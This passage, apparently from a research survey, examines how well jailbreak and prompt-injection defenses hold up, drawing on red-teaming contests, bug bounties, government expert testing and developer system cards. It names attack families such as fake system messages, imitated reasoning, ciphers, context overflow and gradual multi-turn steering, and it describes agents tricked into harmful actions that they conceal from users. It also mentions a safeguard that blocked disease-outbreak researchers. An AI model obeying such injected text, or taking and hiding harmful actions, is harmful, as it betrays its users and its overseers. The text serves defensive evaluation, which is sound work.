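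Their search attacks needed far less than that, with a median of 13 to 110 queries when they succeeded, depending on the defense and model. On Gemini, the median was 13 without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. These figures leave out scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort for the stronger defenses. Even so, several defenses hardly slowed the attacker. The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel were more demanding because they also involved training a model.

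A service could respond by watching for users who send many similar prompts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) tested one such approach, which groups related queries, and found that attackers could still get around it.

Unequal effort also makes it harder to compare published scores. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), the success rates of some multi-turn attacks partly reflect how much searching the tester allowed. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many studies leave each attack at its original settings, so the attacks they compare have different budgets. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit to attacks that take more steps, because the usual success rate counts a success on the first query the same as one on the last.

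Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. In the AgentDojo table, the Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the detector made impossible. Prompt formatting also affects results. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) measured a 32.0% attack success rate against MetaSecAlign with ordinary formatting, and 20.4% on the same 1,000 prompts when the malicious text was marked as untrusted, as the defense is designed to receive it. The rankings above are therefore rough, but these problems are too small to explain a change from 2% to 96%.

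Detectors may still be worth having against people who copy old prompts or give up quickly, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. The contest also provides some evidence for secret checks. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. With PromptGuard, however, submissions succeeded more often than without a defense on five of six models. This probably isn't because the detector helped the attackers, because participants chose how much effort to spend on each challenge, and prizes for the shortest successful text encouraged them to keep submitting variations of attacks that already worked. MELON's result may also be partly due to who tried that challenge and how often.

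## Red-teaming competitions

In a red-teaming competition, organizers invite people to attack AI systems and pay those who succeed. Many people search at once, and the prizes give them a reason to continue after the obvious attacks fail. They also choose their own methods, so they can find attacks the organizers haven't thought of. In the 500-participant contest from the previous section, people broke every scenario, including those an automated search had failed to break. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known static attacks. If unlisted families of attack are easy to find, a large contest is a good place to look for them.

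The organizers of four other large contests have published detailed results. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, an early contest in which participants had to make a chatbot output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants had to write emails that would make an AI email assistant send an unauthorized message.

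Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the other two contests with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants had to make agents break their own rules, such as by disclosing another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (the Injection Arena below), in which participants planted text that an agent would read. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user.

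| Contest | Dates | Participants | Models attacked | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | Over 2,800 | 3 | About 600,000 | 7.7% in practice runs |
| LLMail-Inject | December 2024 to April 2025 | 839 | 2 | 461,640 | Under 1% in the main phase |
| Agent Challenge | March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | 3.4% |
| Injection Arena | Late 2025 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 3.2% |

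Only part of this evidence concerns jailbreaks. Participants in HackAPrompt and some in the Agent Challenge acted as users trying to get around the designer's instructions, while the rest of the attacks were prompt injections. In the Agent Challenge, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, and attacks using planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time. Both averages are above the overall success rate of 3.4%, so they must weight the attempts differently than the overall rate does.

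Gray Swan has repeated the Injection Arena several times since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched its platform in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents. The results below come from the late 2025 round, so they describe models that are now about a year old.

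### How the rules shape the results

HackAPrompt shows how prizes can direct people's effort. Successful prompts scored more points if they were shorter and solved harder challenges, and the score doubled if the target was ChatGPT. Attacks on Flan, a smaller model, had a separate $2,000 prize. The organizers had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, partly because it was the default. But participants sent it only 55,854 practice prompts, compared with 276,506 for ChatGPT and 227,801 for Flan.

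The rules also encouraged the contest's best-known new technique, Context Overflow. Participants had to make the model output exactly the set phrase, but ChatGPT tended to keep writing. One team added thousands of tokens of padding to its prompt, which left the model no room to continue after the phrase. The ChatGPT bonus made this worthwhile despite the penalty for length. The technique solved a problem that the scoring rules had created, and someone seeking instructions for a weapon would have little reason to cut the answer short.

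A judge's criteria can change how large the differences between models appear. In the Injection Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria, mainly concealment, in 53% of those cases, for a reported success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took the action in about 2% of attempts and met the other criteria in 24% of those, for a rate of 0.5%. Gemini was therefore about 17 times as vulnerable as Claude under the contest's rules, but about 8 times if we count harmful actions alone.

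Feedback and time affect how far participants can refine an attack. In the Injection Arena, participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. Participants in LLMail-Inject couldn't see the assistant's output, but they learned which steps of the attack had worked. The Agent Challenge lasted a month, while the students whose attacks shaped the seven-family taxonomy had two hours each. An attack that takes hundreds of tries to develop could easily be missing from the students' collection.

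Even the wording of the instructions may affect how many attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, wrote 45 versions of instructions from five real exercises and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named a broad harm or a very specific one led to more successes than those in between. Including examples also led to more successes, while defining the harm led to fewer. Human attackers might respond differently, but organizers who define a harm carefully could be unintentionally narrowing the search.

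### Did the winning attacks fit existing categories?

None of the four contests' organizers seem to have fixed a taxonomy in advance and counted the successful entries that fell outside it. Their descriptions suggest that most winning attacks were variations on familiar ones.

Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques from the existing literature and new attacks in HackAPrompt. They then had GPT-4 classify 1,000 entries, and its labels agreed with their own about 75% of the time. Almost every entry contained a plain instruction or a combination of instructions. The clearest exception is Context Overflow, which exploits the limit on how much text a model can process. The MLCommons taxonomy gives this as its example of a mechanism that might need a new top-level branch.

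In the Agent Challenge, common strategies included fake system messages, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, and claims that a new session had begun. Several months later, fake reasoning was the most successful strategy in the Injection Arena, succeeding 4.3% of the time. Telling the agent to suppress its doubts succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment 4.0%. Dziemian and colleagues note that researchers had discussed social-engineering strategies like the last two for years. Fake reasoning would probably count as prefix injection, which the seven-family taxonomy already lists.

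These three strategies did only about one percentage point better than the average attempt, whereas the difference between the best and worst models was eight points. The best strategies also depended on whether the agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. We can therefore predict little about whether an attack will work from its category unless we also know the target and the task.

Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each submission, grouped more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced those to 27 strategies. This grouping could easily have hidden a technique that only a few people used by placing it in a larger category.

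The 27 strategies describe what participants did, and so do the parts of HackAPrompt's list that come from its entries. Neither list shows whether its categories predict later attacks. The same is true of the 12 families that Abdelnabi and colleagues derived from successful emails in LLMail-Inject. The researchers used those families to generate 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. This shows that the known families still contain effective attacks, but not how many other families exist.

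### A second phase with the old attacks blocked

One experiment in LLMail-Inject comes closer to testing robustness to new attacks. After the main phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and held a second phase with a blocklist that rejected earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. Participants had to find different wording but could still use the same families of attack.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran several detectors on every email from either phase that had made the assistant call its sending tool. One was a commercial classifier that read only the text. Another, TaskTracker, used a probe to measure how a model's activations changed when it read the email. The third was a language model prompted to look for injections. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught.

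| Detector | Main phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Prompted language model | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifiers did worst both in the main phase and on the later attacks, but the best detector changed. The text classifiers missed many more of the later attacks than of the earlier ones, while TaskTracker missed fewer. Most of the improvement from updating the text classifier carried over, with detection rising by 7.4 points on the earlier attacks and 6.2 on the later ones.

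None of the detectors flagged any of the organizers' harmless synthetic emails, but real emails could be harder to distinguish from attacks. The second phase used only the two simpler email tasks, and participants faced stronger defenses, so the changes in detection can't be attributed to the blocklist alone. Even so, the results suggest that a detector's performance on old attacks can help predict its performance on new ones from the same contest, at least when the differences between detectors are large.

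### Did earlier scores predict the results?

The Gray Swan studies compared robustness with general capability, using GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. In the Injection Arena, the correlation between a model's GPQA score and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. In the Agent Challenge, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness.

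A model's developer seems to be a better predictor of its robustness. Claude models were the most robust in both contests, even though the models and scenarios had changed. But there were only two contests, both with the same host, and several developers sponsored them and received data from them.

Neither comparison shows whether an earlier attack benchmark would have predicted the results. LLMail-Inject provides some evidence, because Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on models that had not been in the contest and compared the results with published scores on AgentDojo and other benchmarks.

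| Model | Attack success on AgentDojo | Attack success with contest emails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | At most 0.2% | 22.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Under 5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 58.0% |

AgentDojo ranked the three models correctly, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The choice of benchmark also mattered, since attacks on GPT-4o had a 0% success rate on AlpacaFarm, another injection test. AgentDojo scores were a poor guide to the level of risk. GPT-5 looked almost immune on AgentDojo, yet more than a fifth of the contest emails worked on it without adaptation. Participants had refined those emails over months against other models, so part of the increase comes from stronger attacks rather than new kinds of attack.

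### Attacks that work on other models

A contest attack can help predict robustness if it also works on models that its author wasn't targeting. HackAPrompt's scores can't show whether attacks do this, because participants chose which model would receive each prompt. For the Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 contest models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

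Success depended greatly on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, which is high given that attacks often failed even when replayed on their original target. But almost none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Another possibility is that the most skilled participants spent more time on the hardest targets. Participants could also develop an attack on one model and then try it on others, so an attack recorded against Opus may already have beaten several weaker models. Some of the 44 attacks may also be near-copies of each other, which would make the result less certain than if all 44 were independent.

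For the library, these explanations matter less than the pattern. The library learns little if a vendor's chatbot resists attacks that beat a weak competitor. Attacks that beat the strongest chatbot on the market would test the others much better, though they couldn't show how the strongest one would handle new attacks.

The Agent Challenge showed a similar asymmetry. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) estimated that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. Some attacks needed hardly any changes. One template worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B with only the harmful task replaced.

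The organizers also turned 4,700 of the contest's attacks into a benchmark and ran it on models that had not taken part, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts, so the attacks were also effective against models they had not been developed on. However, attacks can work less often on a newer model. In the replay of Injection Arena attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in that contest.

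### Why counting successes is misleading

People who find a working attack tend to reuse it. In the Agent Challenge, the top five participants on Gray Swan's leaderboard tied at 924 successes each. The top ten had 8,955 in total, or about 14% of all successes in a contest with almost 2,000 participants. Prizes for total successes rewarded anyone who could make one template work on many models and scenarios.

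The largest group of similar attacks in the Injection Arena contained 63 successful entries, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63, pretending in each that the agent was in a simulation. The organizers removed exact duplicates, but an entry that differed by a single character counted as new. In LLMail-Inject, the 461,640 submissions contained only 208,095 different prompts, so more than half were exact repeats.

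Software can help group similar prompts, but it can overstate how much attacks differ. Abdelnabi and colleagues used an algorithm that left 92,615 of the 208,095 prompts outside any group, and they treat this as a sign of diversity. But the algorithm compared the words in the prompts, so the same trick in different words could look like two unrelated attacks.

Success rates are also hard to compare because they depend on which attempts are counted. HackAPrompt's success rate was 7.7% for practice prompts and 83.2% for formally submitted prompts, because most participants submitted only what had already worked. OpenAI's o3 joined the Agent Challenge late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models, so the success rate of attacks against o3 may be too high compared with the rates for those models.

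Collecting more successful attacks doesn't necessarily help with training either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

### Better measures of discovery

Suppose the library holds a two-week contest to get endings from two chatbots, with the same number of teams attacking each.

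| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful messages | 900 | 60 |
| Median time to a team's first success | 30 hours | 2 hours |
| Distinct techniques per 100 hours of effort | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Second-week successes that need a new category | 0% | 20% |

Chatbot B is easier to break than Chatbot A and has more weaknesses, and participants were still discovering new ones when the contest ended. A had 15 times as many successful attack messages, but the developer could probably fix most of its problems by blocking one or two techniques.

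Time to first success measures how much protection a defense gives against someone starting from scratch. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted tries instead of hours. Teams that eventually succeeded in the main phase needed an average of 89 tries against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the prompted language model. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. The number of tries also varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation of 948 for the language model, so a few persistent teams can dominate the average. A median that includes the unsuccessful teams would be more informative. For example, if six of ten teams never succeed, the median time to success is longer than the contest.

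Abdelnabi and colleagues also report the share of teams that broke each defense at least once, which counts a team only once no matter how many copies of an attack it sends. In the most complex email task, the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. With GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams broke the text classifier on this task, 32% broke the language-model defense and 17% broke all the defenses used together. Teams could still reuse an attack from an earlier task, so success on a later one may require little new discovery.

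The number of distinct techniques found per hour shows whether discovery is slowing down, which the number of successes alone can't show. In the Injection Arena, total successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. That would happen if participants kept finding new techniques or if they kept reusing one reliable template. To tell which, organizers would need to plot the number of distinct techniques against hours of effort, and to decide what counts as a separate technique before looking at the results.

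The share of late entries that need a new category is the most relevant measure for this topic, since it applies the frozen-tree test from the taxonomy section to a contest. Organizers could build a taxonomy from the first half of the entries and freeze it. People who don't know when each entry arrived would then sort the successful entries from both halves into its categories or "none of these". Each technique should count only once per team, so that a popular template doesn't make the taxonomy look more complete than it is.

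LLMail-Inject's public data includes the time, team and phase of each entry, so other researchers could already try this. The second phase would be especially useful because its blocklist gave participants a reason to look for different attacks. In most contests, someone with a working template can earn more by reusing it than by searching for a new category of attack, so a low share of new categories may be partly due to the prize structure.

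## Bounties, government tests and attacks on deployed systems

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are detectors meant to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid attackers, members of the public and government experts have tried to get past them, and Anthropic has changed the design several times in response. We can therefore compare Anthropic's early tests with the results of later attacks.

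### Training on listed hazards and known attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained on data generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then had these translated, paraphrased or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model wrote more attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The training data therefore covered both hazard categories and attack families. One classifier reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

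Anthropic first invited 405 outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 took an active part and together spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted as a success if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

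However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed almost harmless, and others got answers so long that they happened to contain many of the expected details.

The researchers then built a more practical version of the classifiers, focused on chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on it. They assembled jailbreaks from reusable parts and held out 5,681 that used parts missing from the training data. A few of these were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. The held-out jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model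 by 23.7%.

This is a good result on unfamiliar attacks, but it may be slightly too favorable. The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks in their test collection as possible, within limits on false positives. Some held-out parts may also have belonged to the same families as parts used in training. For example, a held-out cipher may have been similar to ciphers in the training data.

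Another of their experiments directly supports wide coverage. With false positives held fixed, the classifiers generally caught more attacks when the training data included more transformations. This experiment used a quarter of the usual amount of data, so the improvement probably came from variety rather than extra examples. *AttentionSwitch* found no such benefit in its much smaller comparison.

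### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a classifier-protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

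The automated test results had given little reason to expect this. Sharma and colleagues had found that no single transformation in their collection could get answers to all ten of their questions, but several hundred people searching for a week found a technique that worked on all eight of theirs.

The most successful strategies were ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing alarming words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. All of these were known, and the classifiers' training had even included attempts to set up coded communication. Persistent search within known kinds of attack seems to have been enough to get past the classifiers, as with most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke.

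Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed them.

On the other hand, counting only universal jailbreaks makes a defense look stronger than it is. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. In the challenge, three of the four people who got all the answers did so without what Anthropic counted as a universal jailbreak, a difference that wouldn't matter to someone who wanted the information.

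### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed. Reconstruction attacks split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. Output obfuscation disguises the answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without reading the question. Glukhov and colleagues had already used both ideas in 2023, when they based two of their arguments against output filters on split requests and private codes.

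These attacks are less useful to the attacker because disguising text makes the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly without a disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

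Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that evaluates the question and answer together. It then reduced the compute needed by having a less compute-intensive detector check everything first and pass on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, this detector is a probe on the model's own activations. The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

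| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The universal jailbreaks of the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates, and the one against the second system took 100. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. The reduction in cost and refusals is much clearer than the improvement in robustness, because the counts of jailbreaks are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks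 on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions, payments and underlying models also changed between some of the tests.

A bounty can fail to find universal jailbreaks that exist. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants found none in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. If every hour had the same chance of producing one, this result would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours. An expert probably gets much more done in an hour than the average participant, so a determined expert might need far less time.

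### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards for most of the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. The report measures progress by how long an expert needs to find one.

An expert needed 10 minutes to get one system to answer forbidden biological questions, using an attack that was already public. With a system released six months later, this took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Well-known attacks no longer seemed to be enough, so defending against them had made the system much harder to break. But someone who could invent a new attack needed only about a working day. The new jailbreak could still have belonged to a known family of attacks.

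The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of harm the attacker wants to cause. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's testing team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers had concentrated their extra safeguards on biology. A good result for one hazard category is therefore weak evidence of robustness in the others, even when the attacker uses the same family of techniques. Times also differed widely between providers, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes and others five hours.

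Greater capability explains little of the improvement. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into safeguards.

These times are rough measures because they depend on the skill of a few testers, who also improve with practice. They can also fall suddenly when somebody automates the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defense that once took an expert a day to break might take the next attacker much less human time, even if the defense hasn't changed.

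Davies says outsiders find the subject hard to follow because social media posts make models look easy to break, while some company papers make them look very secure. People usually post the attacks that worked and not the hundreds that failed, and companies can choose which tests to publish. Attackers who give up also have no reason to announce it, so we can't work out how often attacks succeed by counting published jailbreaks.

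### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, The Decoder reports. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure may therefore not apply to the system people later used.

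OpenAI also opened a bounty for GPT-5.5 that month. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) gives the terms as $25,000 for the first single prompt that gets answers to all five biological questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. The bounty covered only the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. An attack that built up over several messages wouldn't have qualified, so an unclaimed prize would be little evidence of robustness to such attacks.

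According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the GPT-5.6 system card, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for that model in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test that is more relevant to unseen attacks. OpenAI collected jailbreaks written by attacker models, half of them from a model that it hadn't used to generate training data. Without outside classifiers, Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biological attacks and 91.5% of the cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% and 59.0%, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement because the attackers had designed their prompts to beat earlier models.

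The system card combines the results for the two kinds of attacker. If every failure came from the held-out half, those attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time for biology and 17% for cyber, so their actual success rates were at most that high. These limits are encouraging, although a held-out attacker can still write prompts from a familiar family. OpenAI also reports an improvement against attackers that adapted over several turns, which it describes as quite different from those used in training.

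OpenAI's automated tests of the whole system, including classifiers, come close to separating old attacks from new ones:

| What the testers tried | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing | No qualifying exploits |
| Systematic variations of established attacks | No successful exploits |
| Searches for new techniques | More jailbreaks, which gave help with developing exploits |

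The first two results come from a benchmark for writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of security flaws. If the library's chatbot had these results, we would conclude that its developer had dealt with the listed tricks and their close variants, but that a new trick could still work. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations for the new jailbreaks.

The rows aren't a fair measure of novelty, though. Getting some help with an exploit is easier than getting a working one, so the third row may reflect a lower standard. OpenAI gives no success rates, and much of its internal testing relied on access that ordinary attackers lack, such as access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. In one part of the search, running the model under test alone took about 200,000 GPU-hours. The new techniques may also be new methods within known families.

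Four private companies also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To be rated severe, a jailbreak had to get past the policies without making the model much less capable. SecureBio, another outside group, found that the protected system refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

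These are summaries of a longer internal report that OpenAI keeps confidential, partly because the details could help attackers. That is a sensible reason, but without the details outsiders can't sort the new jailbreaks into families themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions plans for a common jailbreak rating system with other companies. This could make results easier to compare, especially if it recorded whether each attack was a new prompt, method or family.

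### Two attacks from the summer of 2026

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time.

The researchers gradually steered the conversations toward forbidden subjects. Participants in Anthropic's private bounty had already used this approach, and the taxonomy from the Sapienza student challenge includes it under data poisoning. This family of attacks is therefore old, but a developer could do well in every category of the MLCommons benchmark without facing it, because the benchmark excludes multi-turn attacks.

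The 88% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the low success rates that developers publish. It is the highest rate in the test, and getting some information about biological weapons is easier than getting detailed answers to a whole set of dangerous questions. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so safeguards can evidently obstruct legitimate work while other people get around them.

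*Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) described a technique called Cryptographic Context Injection, which uses encryption to conceal malicious instructions. Under the MLCommons taxonomy, it would probably count as encoding abuse, which would make it a new method in a known family. It might belong elsewhere in Iyer and colleagues' grid because it relies on more than a prompt's wording. Ball, Gluch and colleagues had already used encrypted requests in their 2025 proof about fast filters, so the general idea was public before anyone reported this attack.

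Both accounts are short press reports on other people's research, and more technical detail could change how we classify the attacks. As described, neither attack is convincing evidence of a new family. The accounts suggest that developers should worry at least as much about new versions of gradual steering and encoding as about entirely unknown kinds of attack.

### Monitoring and fast repair

Developers don't claim that their safeguards will stop every attack. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make them hard to find. It also watches for suspicious accounts, makes the model refuse more of their requests, and can ban them. Its rapid-response team investigates new jailbreaks around the clock. Anthropic has described similar plans to monitor users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and to update the classifiers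 when someone finds a weakness.

Monitoring can catch attackers through their failed attempts. Suppose a reader needs about 2,000 attempts to find a message that gets the library's chatbot to name the murderer, and the library suspends an account after 20 blocked messages. The reader would need about 100 accounts. This protection works even if the successful message belongs to a family of attacks nobody has listed, as long as the detector recognizes enough of the failed messages.

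An attacker can avoid much of this by practicing on another system. Contest attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on others, so an attacker might start with a prompt that needs only a few tries. Attackers can also share accounts or buy a working jailbreak. If the detector doesn't recognize a new family of attacks at all, neither the failed attempts nor the successful one will trigger an alarm.

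Once an attack succeeds, the usefulness of a fix depends on how far it generalizes. In *Rapid Response*, defenses that adapted to a few examples did worse on altered versions of the same attacks. If a fix blocks only the reported prompt, the developer has to fix each variation separately, as the UK AI Security Institute expected after testing GPT-5.6. Covering many known jailbreaks might help even when it doesn't prevent the first successful attack, because a detector trained on many variations may need fewer examples to learn a new one.

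How much damage an attacker does before the repair depends on how many answers they need. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single bad answer matters less. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needed detailed answers at all ten steps of a process, the chance of getting them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

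That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but with a universal jailbreak they aren't, because a technique that works at one step will probably work at the next. An attacker could collect all ten answers in an afternoon. A quick repair can prevent the next person from doing the same, but the first attacker still has the answers. Even that limited protection is unavailable for models whose parameters anyone can download, since users can switch off the monitoring and the developer can't repair copies it doesn't control.

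## Studies that try to predict attack success from cheaper tests

Bounties and expert testing are slow and expensive, and developers have to repeat them after every major change to a system. A cheap test on known attacks could often replace them if its results reliably matched theirs, a property usually called predictive validity. To measure it, a tester scores several systems on the cheap test, later scores them with a bounty or expert testing, and compares the results.

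### Comparing two rankings

Suppose the library tests five vendors' chatbots on listed attacks in January, and experts attack the same five chatbots in June.

| Chatbot | January success rate | January rank | June success rate | June rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| B | 5% | 2 | 35% | 3 |
| C | 9% | 3 | 30% | 2 |
| D | 14% | 4 | 60% | 4 |
| E | 30% | 5 | 90% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation, like Kendall's τ, runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a chatbot's two ranks and n is the number of chatbots. Only B and C change places, by one rank each, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/120, or 0.9. The January test would therefore have been a good guide to which vendor to choose, but it would have badly underestimated the risk, since the June rates were three to ten times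 as high.

Suppose all five vendors train on the listed attacks, and the library repeats the January test with 100 attacks per chatbot. Four chatbots block everything, and one lets a single attack through. The four share an average rank of 2.5, and the other gets rank 5. The correlation with June is 0.71 if the failure is E's and −0.71 if it is A's, so one response out of 500 can reverse the result. If all five chatbots score zero, there is no ranking to compare. Many of the static scores that Nasr and colleagues compared with adaptive attacks were zero.

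### Plain requests as a predictor

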